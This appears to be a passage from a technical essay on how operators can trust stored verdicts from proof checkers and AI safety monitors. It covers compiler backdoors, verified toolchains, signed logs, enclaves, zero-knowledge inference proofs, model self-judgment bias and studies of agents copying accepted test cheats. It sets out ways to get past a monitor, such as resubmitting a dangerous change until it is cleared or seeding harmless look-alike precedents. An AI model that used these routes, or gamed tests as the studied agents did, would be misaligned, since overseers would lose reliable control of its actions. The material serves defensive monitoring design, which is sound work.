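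The cache should then store each checker's result separately, along with the checker's version. When #14806 was discovered, there was still reason to trust a proof that nanoda had accepted, because nanoda had rejected the known exploits. After #14807, acceptance by both checkers was no longer enough, and the operator had to recheck the proof with the repaired versions. If the entry had said only "accepted by both", the operator would have had to recheck the proof in either case.

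## What a certified toolchain guarantees about a stored verdict

Lean's kernel and nanoda are separate programs, but each depends on a compiler, libraries, an operating system and a processor. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong verdict even if the checker's code is correct. A certified toolchain is a set of tools with proofs that they work correctly, and using one removes some of these dependencies from the trusted base.

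### A backdoor that the source code doesn't show

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, the machine code that the computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how an attacker can exploit this. Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, described the attack in three steps:

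1. He changed the source code of a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password.
2. He added a second change, which recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both changes into the new binary.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both changes from the source.

Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another compiler with both backdoors.

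A proof checker would be as good a target as a login program. An infected compiler could recognize the source of Lean's kernel and produce a binary that accepts any proof containing a certain number. Reviewers could read all of the kernel's source and find nothing wrong, and rechecking the stored proofs with the same binary would confirm the false ones.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper first presented in 2005, describes a test for this attack. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short post in 1998. To test a compiler binary A, a programmer needs A's source code and a second compiler, T:

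1. Compile A's source with A itself. If the result isn't identical to A, something in the process varies, such as a time stamp, and the programmer has to fix that first.
2. Compile A's source with T. The result, B, has different bytes from A because T translates differently, but it should behave the same way.
3. Compile A's source with B. Since B should behave like A, the result should match A bit for bit.

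A never runs in the last two steps, so a backdoor in A can't copy itself into the result. If the files match, A does only what its source describes. A mismatch may come from a backdoor or an ordinary bug. When Wheeler used the compiler GCC to test a small C compiler called tcc, he first had to resolve problems with 8-bit values and high-precision constants. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) adds a formal proof of the method and applies it to GCC and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

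T may be slow and may even contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects how T compiles A's source. Correlated errors matter less here than they did for Knight and Leveson's programs, because T has to translate only one program correctly and most of its errors would cause a mismatch.

The test shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. The three kernel bugs of summer 2026 were in Lean's source code, so a Lean binary containing them could have passed.

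### Proving the tool or checking each output

To show that the source is also right, developers can prove the tool correct. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof in Rocq that the assembly code it produces behaves only in ways the C source allows. In 2011 John Regehr's group at the University of Utah reported testing C compilers with random programs. The group found wrong translations in every other compiler it tested, but none in the development version of CompCert at the time, after spending about six years of processor time on it. The errors it had found in earlier versions were in parts the proof didn't cover.

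Leroy's proof is about CompCert as Rocq represents it. Rocq translates that representation into the programming language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then produces the binary. A backdoor in that OCaml compiler could still get into the CompCert binary. Wheeler cites an argument by Wolfgang Goerigk that, for this reason, a compiler proof must extend to the binary.

The proof of CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of ML, extends to the compiler's own machine code. Its developers defined the compiler as a function in the logic of HOL4 and had HOL4 derive what this function returns for the compiler's own source code. The resulting theorem states the exact bytes of the compiled compiler. Combined with the correctness proof, it shows that those bytes translate programs correctly, and no other compiler is involved in producing them. Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Its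 developers proved that its machine code accepts only theorems that are true in HOL's logic.

Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks each translation instead of proving the compiler correct. After the compiler runs, a second program tries to prove that the output behaves like the source, and rejects the output if it can't.

Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 required both methods. (This kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware, and is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.) In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's C code, about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and assumed that the C compiler worked correctly. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein largely removed that assumption, using automatic provers to compare the binary with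 the C code. The comparison worked at GCC's first optimization level and, for most of seL4, at the second.

| Tool | What the proof covers | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | The assembly code behaves as the C source allows | Rocq, the formal descriptions of C and assembly, the OCaml tools, the assembler and linker |
| CakeML | The machine code, including the compiler's own, behaves like the ML source | HOL4, the formal descriptions of ML and the processor, the operating system, the hardware |
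| Candle | Every theorem it accepts is true in HOL's logic | The same as for CakeML, and the assumptions about sets used to prove the logic sound |
| seL4, with the 2013 check | The binary meets the specification | Isabelle and the automatic provers, the specification, handwritten assembly code, the hardware |

A proof about one version of a compiler covers everything that version produces, so nobody has to store evidence with each output, but a new version needs a new proof. Translation validation produces evidence for each output, and that evidence still holds after the developers change the compiler. CompCert combines the two methods. An unproved program decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a proved checker examines each decision.

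### Errors underneath Lean's kernel

Lean's official kernel has no such proof. It is a C++ program that uses Lean's runtime, which manages memory, and GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The Lean Language Reference's notes on version 4.33.1 describe errors in both.

The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow it. The runtime would then free memory that the kernel was still using, which the attacker could exploit to prove False. (A signed 32-bit counter overflows at about 2.1 billion references, which fill 17 GB at 8 bytes each. This presumably explains the memory requirement.) nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it was unaffected. lean4lean is itself a Lean program, so it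 may miss errors of this kind.

GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases used to include version 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0. By default, its kernel also rejects numbers larger than 128 MB, which keeps the arithmetic within a range where GMP has had plenty of use.

CakeML's proofs cover its memory management and its arithmetic with large numbers, so Candle's theorem rules out errors in either. If memory runs out, Candle may stop without an answer, but it won't accept a false theorem.

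Lean also lets a proof skip the kernel's calculation by running compiled code and treating the result as an axiom, which is much faster for long calculations. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and any fast code that replaces a slower logical definition.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a case in which such a replacement was wrong. The security company was using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method when it found an error in a function that extracts part of a text. If the part started at an astronomically large position, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire original. A proof could therefore show that an empty text equals a nonempty one and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction. The editor displayed its usual check marks. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch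 within five days.

External checkers can't recheck proofs that use compiled code, because they can't access Lean's compiler. For anyone using such a checker, the stored proof provides little more evidence than the compiled program's answer. The axiom listing reveals these proofs, but searching it for one particular name may miss them. Lean's manual gives the name as Lean.trustCompiler, while the listing in Trail of Bits' example contained a name generated for that theorem. An operator should therefore accept only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

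### Signed logs and trusted hardware

Nobody can prove a theorem like Candle's about a learned monitor without an exact definition of a correct safety verdict. Even Wheeler's test has no direct equivalent for such a monitor, because the monitor's weights have no readable source code.

A hidden flaw could still pass from one monitor to the next, as in Thompson's compiler. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model with an unusual preference write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model acquired the preference, although the numbers had no visible connection to it. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. If a company trains its next monitor on the last one's stored verdicts, a reviewer reading them might see nothing wrong. Taking the verdicts from a monitor with a different base model would be roughly like using a second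 compiler.

However, an operator can establish where a verdict came from. The simplest way is a signed log. The monitor's server signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry hasn't changed. If each entry contains a hash of the previous one, they can also detect a deletion from the middle of the log. But whoever holds the secret key can sign a verdict that no model gave. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly points out that external audit logs can't establish that a specific model produced a specific output.

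Trusted hardware gives stronger evidence. Some processors and cloud services can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to show customers that an agent's developer really ran the safety check it advertises:

1. The platform computes a hash of the program as it loads it into the enclave.
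2. The program runs the agent and the safety check, then computes a hash of the user's request and the reply.
3. The platform signs both hashes with a key that the developer can't read.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published program and with the exchange they saw.

Jin and colleagues tried altering the safety program, the signed document and the reply, and verification caught all 210 attempts. The enclave made the agent and the safety checks 25% to 38% slower, and each signature took another tenth of a second. Renting the machine cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

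In these experiments, the models ran outside the enclave, and the program sent its questions to Llama Guard 3 through an external service. The signature therefore shows that the right program asked for a verdict, but users have to trust that the service ran the right model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) puts the model inside the enclave. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted tests, so neither has to show their material to the other. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed record that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the data. Later, each answer a user receives can come with a signed statement that it came from the model with that score.

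The prototype tested a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters:

| | In the enclave | On an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave thus cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues also mention a factor of 21.7, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost arose because their enclave couldn't use a GPU, and they expect the factor to fall to about five with GPUs that support enclaves.

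The accuracy differs partly because the prototype stored the model's weights at lower precision to fit the model into the enclave's limited memory. The design lets a developer audit such a reduced version and deploy the original, with a signed record that one came from the other. That record doesn't show that the two behave alike, so the audit's verdict may not hold for the model customers use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a verdict

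A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that a model with those weights produced a given answer to a given input, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed bundling such proofs to verify a model's test results. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that fits in a single message.) At the time, the computation required ruled this out for all but tiny models. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, zkLLM, another system from 2024, needed several minutes for a model with seven billion parameters.

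Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which is meant to let users detect, for example, when a routing service secretly substitutes another model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system for models with public weights and compares it with FlashProve.

| System | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
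| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes for one inference |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |

The systems ran on different hardware and don't prove exactly the same thing, so the table shows only the rough trend. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), also from November, still cites 86 to 174 tokens per minute as the state of the art for whole sequences. Sable's time is equivalent to about 2,650 tokens per minute.

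Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. If each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review were that long, proving all the verdicts would cost about $46 and take one GPU 18.5 hours.

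An agent can't wait a minute and a half for each permission. South and colleagues suggest delivering the answer immediately and proving it afterwards, or proving only the answers that somebody challenges. If 1% of a provider's stored verdicts differ from what the committed model would have produced, challenging 300 verdicts at random has a 95% chance of exposing at least one mismatch and costs about $19.

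By default, FlashProve proves a single token, the model's most likely next token. That suits a monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". But FlashProve was tested on inputs of 1,024 tokens and Sable on inputs of up to 16,384, while a long coding session can exceed 100,000.

The proofs also apply only to a modified version of the model. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. Solberg therefore proves statements about a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. An operator who wants proofs has to run the whole-number version as the monitor and measure its miss rate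 separately.

The trusted base also includes the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean but only tested the programs that carry it out, and testing can miss serious errors. *The Ouroboros of ZK*, by Firsov and Livshits, cites a study of more than 140 bugs in zero-knowledge systems and describes one that an auditor found in the blockchain project Linea's verifier, which had only 948 lines. Such systems compute each of the verifier's questions from everything the prover has sent so far. Linea's verifier left out some of those values, so a dishonest prover could choose them afterwards and get a false proof accepted.

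### What a verdict's origin leaves open

Signed logs, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a given model produced a given verdict on a given input, but not that the verdict is right.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 recognized only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 13% of the messages it cleared were unsafe. Each of those false clearances could have come with a valid signature. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the published safety check and practice getting past it. South and colleagues similarly write about audits that a verified evaluation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

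A genuine record can also mislead by omission. Suppose a developer wants clearance for a dangerous change and submits it ten times with slightly different wording. If the monitor misses 17% of dangerous changes and its errors are independent, it has an 84% chance of clearing at least one version. The developer can then present only that verdict, with a valid proof. The monitor should log each request before answering it, so that a reviewer can see the other nine attempts.

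### Records that depend on cryptography

All this evidence relies on cryptography, which is secure only if certain calculations are too hard for anyone to carry out. An attacker who can forge signatures can add a "safe" verdict to the log and give it last year's date.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies don't name the algorithms and aren't publishing their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

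The operator of a verdict log can't tell from the statement whether the algorithms in use are affected. Enclave signatures and zero-knowledge proofs may depend on different mathematics from the log's signatures, so the operator has to check which algorithms each kind of record uses.

Since the weaknesses have always existed, an old signature made with an affected algorithm is no safer than a new one. Operators should therefore re-sign their existing records under a post-quantum standard before attackers can forge the old signatures. Once forgery is practical, re-signing no longer helps, because nobody can tell which old entries are genuine. Using two algorithms based on different mathematics also gives some protection if one fails. Wheeler recommended the same precaution for hashes when checking old copies of a compiler.

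Stored Lean proofs don't depend on signatures in this way, because a sound checker will reject an invalid proof even if the cryptography has been broken.

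## How language models treat their own earlier judgments

A signed log can show that the monitor cleared the upload code last week, but not whether it would clear the same code today or whether seeing the old clearance would influence its verdict. Researchers have studied both questions, though mostly on tasks other than safety verdicts.

### Whether a model gives the same verdict twice

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better answer in each of 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its own majority verdict. About half the pairs got the same verdict nearly every time, but for more than a quarter, over 20% of verdicts differed from the majority. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts on plainly dangerous commands should be steadier.

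Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. When the temperature was set to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token, the rate fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the servers. But the main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and if the temperature-zero runs did the same, a preference for the first answer could explain part of what remains.

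Other measurements vary widely. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that the most consistent judge on one benchmark gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three scorings of the same table agreed 68.6% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, rating how aligned other models' answers were, gave identical scores in three runs at temperature zero on 94% of items. Detailed scores leave more room for variation than a plain "safe" or "unsafe", so these figures can't replace a test of the monitor itself.

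Repeatability is also a poor sign of quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 16 judges for consistency at temperature zero. They turned off response caching, which would have made any judge look consistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, the judges averaged 0.94 on one benchmark and 0.91 on a harder one. The most consistent judge, the small model Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.99 on the first benchmark but also had the strongest position bias, favoring one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

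If each run has a 5% chance of departing from the monitor's usual verdict, two runs on the same action will disagree 9.5% of the time.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments reduces such disagreement. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 votes matched it 95% of the time. A cache makes voting less expensive, because the operator runs the 11 judgments once and reuses the result. But voting only makes the monitor's usual verdict more likely to be returned, whether or not it is correct. If a single vote misses a particular dangerous action 17% of the time, a majority of 11 independent votes will miss it about 0.5% of the time. If a single vote misses it 60% of the time, the majority will miss it 75% of the time.

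Votes under one set of instructions may also share a bias from the wording. When Yagubyan rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Computers store decimals with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

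A model's server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that is fast for that batch size. The monitor's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. They gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, all with the same first 102 tokens. When they used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies matched.

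*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from a small Llama model with and without batching. Most pairs of replies matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then quickly diverged. A monitor that answers in one word should therefore be less affected by batching than one that first writes out its reasoning, because an early change in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

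Batch size is one of several causes. Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts, and the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025). According to *Vosti* (2026), fixing the arithmetic won't help unless the serving software also supplies the same input and the same cached beginning of the prompt.

Making answers exactly repeatable slows generation. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a batch of 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of them required a repeatable answer. Their own system generates text at full speed, recalculates it in groups of fixed size and goes back if a token differs. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to the same size during generation. An operator could use such a system only for verdicts that will enter the cache. An auditor could then rerun the monitor and confirm a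 log entry exactly.

### Models that judge their own actions

Many coding agents review their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models judge an action differently when it appears to be their own. Chat software divides a conversation into turns and labels each as the user's or the model's. The experiments used three arrangements:

- **Baseline:** the action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, and the model rates it.
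- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

The four main datasets covered code and the use of computer tools.

| What the models judged | Effect of presenting it as their own |
|---|---|
| Whether their patches for real software problems were correct | AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.92 (previous turn) or 0.89 (same turn) |
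| Whether their patches were safe, after a comment hidden in the code had led them to add a vulnerability | In one setting, approval became five times as likely |
| The risk of actions in 200 prepared scenarios, half involving phishing or scam emails | Some ratings moved sharply towards lower risk |
| The risk of their actions as an email assistant that could leak confidential documents | Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 0 out of 10, after rating it 9 or 10 in the baseline |

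AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. The model misranked about 1 such pair in 100 in the baseline, compared with 8 or 11 in 100 when the patches were presented as its own. Most of the increase in errors came from higher ratings for faulty patches. The hidden comments in the second dataset are an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read.

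Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The large shifts appeared when the patch was in the model's own previous turn and the model had actually written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 even with the patches in Claude's previous turn. A developer who tests a monitor only on prepared examples that the monitor did not write could therefore miss the problem.

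Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code and found no consistent effect on the bias.

The effect has exceptions. In a side experiment with essays that the models hadn't written, seven of the ten models judged an essay more harshly when the prompt presented it as their own. The main tests were short and simple, so they don't show how strong the bias is in a coding session with hundreds of steps.

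The study tested how models judge their own actions, so it is an inference that a monitor would also go easy on its own old verdicts. The inference is most plausible for a monitor that runs as one long conversation, because its old clearances then appear in its own turns. It is weaker for a cache that copies an old verdict into the user's turn of a new conversation, because telling the model there that it was the author had little effect. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to ask the agent for a rating as a follow-up question, because the server can then reuse its calculations for the conversation so far.

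### Showing a model its earlier answer

Experiments with factual questions are closer to the case of stored verdicts. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model, and chose again. In some trials the prompt showed the model's first answer, and in others it showed "xx" instead.

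The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible, averaged over all kinds of advice. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer gave it no new information.

The model did more than copy. In an easier task, choosing the even number from a pair, the prompt sometimes showed the wrong number in place of the model's answer. The model corrected 74.5% of these obvious mistakes and left the rest in place.

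The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues' prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. The model would otherwise have taken that answer for its own, whereas Khullar and colleagues relabeled text in the user's turn. This difference may explain why the two findings about stated authorship seem to conflict.

They also found that the model gave too much weight to disagreement. When its answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as probability theory would justify. Even when GPT-4o could see its answer, it abandoned that answer 84% of the time after opposing advice. A monitor that sees its old "unsafe" verdict next to the agent's objection might therefore give in too easily, which is another reason to remove the agent's prose, as Anthropic does.

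In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) varied only whether an answer appeared in the model's turn or the user's. They asked six open models how confident they were in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions, so most of the answers were wrong. Confidence in the same option was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn brought confidence closer to actual accuracy without retraining.

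An operator may want to store a confidence level with each verdict to decide later which ones to recheck. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, while its token probabilities follow the evidence and correctness more closely. The probability the monitor assigns to the word "safe" when it gives the verdict is therefore probably more useful than a percentage it writes afterwards.

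In 2024 Rickard Stureborg and colleagues found that when a model scored several qualities of a text in one reply, its later scores leaned towards its earlier ones. Psychologists call this anchoring. A monitor that judges ten commands in one reply could have the same problem, with a first "safe" making a second "safe" more likely, though the study didn't test commands.

### Errors that spread through memory

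Some agents save their completed tasks and consult the most similar ones when a new task arrives. In 2025 Zidi Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a saved one, the agent's output usually resembled the saved output, including its mistakes. The agent then saved the new output, so errors accumulated. Saving only results that passed a quality check, and deleting records that had been unhelpful, improved performance by about ten percentage points on average compared with saving everything.

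A monitor that consults its old safety verdicts can filter which ones it stores. AgentTrust's guarded memory, for example, admits only cases on which two judges agree. But this kind of filter checks each entry separately, and a correct entry can still mislead. Xiong and colleagues found that some records of past successes were poor guides to later tasks that looked similar.

In 2025, Shen Dong and colleagues showed that an ordinary user with no access to an agent's memory store could plant harmful records in it by sending the agent suitable requests. An agent under review might do something similar to its monitor by first submitting several harmless changes that look like the dangerous one it intends to make. The monitor would be right to clear each harmless change, but together the clearances would provide misleading precedents for the dangerous one.

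### What agents do when they see a cheat accepted

Stored clearances can also influence the agents under review if those agents can read them. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents that couldn't finish to stop and explain why. In most experiments, an automatic check labeled any program that passed the tests "accepted", so every program that cheated successfully received a false clearance.

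Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained an accepted cheat.

The verdict attached to a cheat affected how often agents copied it, but many still cheated after seeing cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too.

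Vaid offers two explanations, and both can be true. The first is that an accepted cheat may act as permission. Among agents working alone who had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and had not read this. The second is that a visible cheat supplies a working method, which would explain why agents also copied rejected cheats. An operator who only corrects the label addresses the permission but not the method.

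Agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat more often (84 of 84 times) than the same cheat shown as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). The spread of cheating therefore doesn't depend on agents preferring their own work.

The effect lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only the first agent's notes, where the rates were 39% and 32%.

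Warnings worked best before the cheat had been approved. After an honest teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabeled, compared with 82% if the record labeled it "accepted".

These numbers apply to some models more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest agents were bound to fail every problem. Ordinary work can usually be done honestly, so agents should be less tempted to cheat.

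The results suggest that the operator of a verdict log should hide false clearances from other agents as soon as they are found, and keep them in a private log for investigation. The experiments didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading, and Vaid recommends testing this.

### Judging again before seeing the old verdict

Suppose an operator doubts the old clearance of the upload code and wants the monitor to look again. The evidence favors the following order:

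1. Start a new conversation and put the code in the user's turn, without the old verdict or its reasons.
2. Record the new verdict.
3. Have an ordinary program compare it with the stored one.
4. If they differ, collect more fresh verdicts or ask a person. Anyone who needs the old reasons can read them at this point.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but none of the studies above tested the whole of it on stored safety verdicts.

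| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Judging an action in a new conversation | Khullar and colleagues tested it on code and tool use, and it avoided the bias |
| Hiding the earlier answer | Kumaran and colleagues tested it on factual questions, and the model changed its mind more readily |
| Moving the earlier answer to the user's turn | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions, and it reduced overconfidence |
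| Taking a majority of several verdicts | Yagubyan tested it on comparisons of answers, and it made verdicts more stable |
| Comparing a new safety verdict with the old one only afterwards | Untested |
| Removing withdrawn clearances from agents' view | Untested |

Even with the old verdict hidden, agreement is only modest evidence that the clearance was right, because the same model may overlook the same danger twice. The procedure also takes at least as much work as judging the code for the first time, so it makes sense only for a sample of requests and for cases with a particular reason for doubt.

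## Setting and auditing an error rate for reused verdicts

Rejudging a random sample of requests also shows how often the cache is wrong. When a verdict has no certificate, a measured error rate is the only justification for reusing it. The most developed methods for controlling that rate come from semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for new questions with similar meanings.

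### What an error budget limits

The operator of such a cache sets an error budget *δ*, which limits the errors as a share of all requests:

(wrong reused answers) / (all requests) ≤ *δ*

The error rate is calculated over all requests, including those the model answered afresh. Suppose a cache handles 10,000 requests, reuses an answer for 2,000 of them and has an error budget of 1%. It may return 100 wrong answers, which is 5% of the answers it reuses. So a cache that reuses few answers can meet a strict budget even if its entries are unreliable, as happened in the replay of agents' code changes.

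### Fixed thresholds

The simplest caches reuse a stored answer whenever the similarity between the embeddings of the new and stored questions exceeds a fixed threshold. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured the results on 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches. Both columns give shares of all requests.

| Threshold | Chat prompts: reused / wrong | Web searches: reused / wrong |
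|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% / 11.4% | 85.6% / 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% / 5.2% | 28.1% / 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% / 2.7% | 10.9% / 1.4% |

Even with a similarity threshold of 0.99, the error rate exceeds the 1% limit on both streams. Questions with similar embeddings can need different answers, such as how to pause a subscription and how to cancel it. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) found that right and wrong matches overlap heavily in similarity and that the best threshold varies widely from one stored entry to another.

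### vCache's rule for each entry

vCache therefore learns a separate rule for every entry. When a request arrives, it does the following:

1. It finds the most similar stored question.
2. It estimates *p*, the probability that the stored answer is right at this degree of similarity. The estimate comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to that entry's own history, and vCache uses a pessimistic version of the curve because the history is short.
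3. It asks the model afresh with probability at least 1 − *δ*/(1 − *p*), and otherwise reuses the stored answer.
4. If it asked the model, it compares the new answer with the stored one and adds the result to the entry's history.

The formula in step 3 follows from the error budget *δ*. The cache makes a mistake only if it reuses an answer and that answer is wrong. If it gets a fresh answer with probability *e*, the probability of a mistake is (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*), which is at most *δ* when *e* is at least 1 − *δ*/(1 − *p*). With a budget of 1%, an entry that is right 95% of the time requires a fresh answer for 80% of matching requests. An entry that is right 98% of the time requires one for half of them, and an entry that is right at least 99% of the time can always be reused.

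Schroeder and colleagues prove that vCache stays within its error budget, assuming that requests are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the S-shaped curve describes the matches correctly. In their experiments, it stayed within budget and had up to 12.5 times as many reuses as the alternatives or up to 26 times fewer errors.

The drawback is that each entry needs its own history of comparisons before it can be reused. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, replayed vCache on three public streams. vCache never reuses an entry with fewer than four comparisons, and 33% to 64% of its decisions involved such an entry. It made only 12% to 55% of the errors its budget allowed. An operator who stores safety verdicts may welcome fewer errors, but the cache saves less work than it could.

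### Calibrating a threshold once

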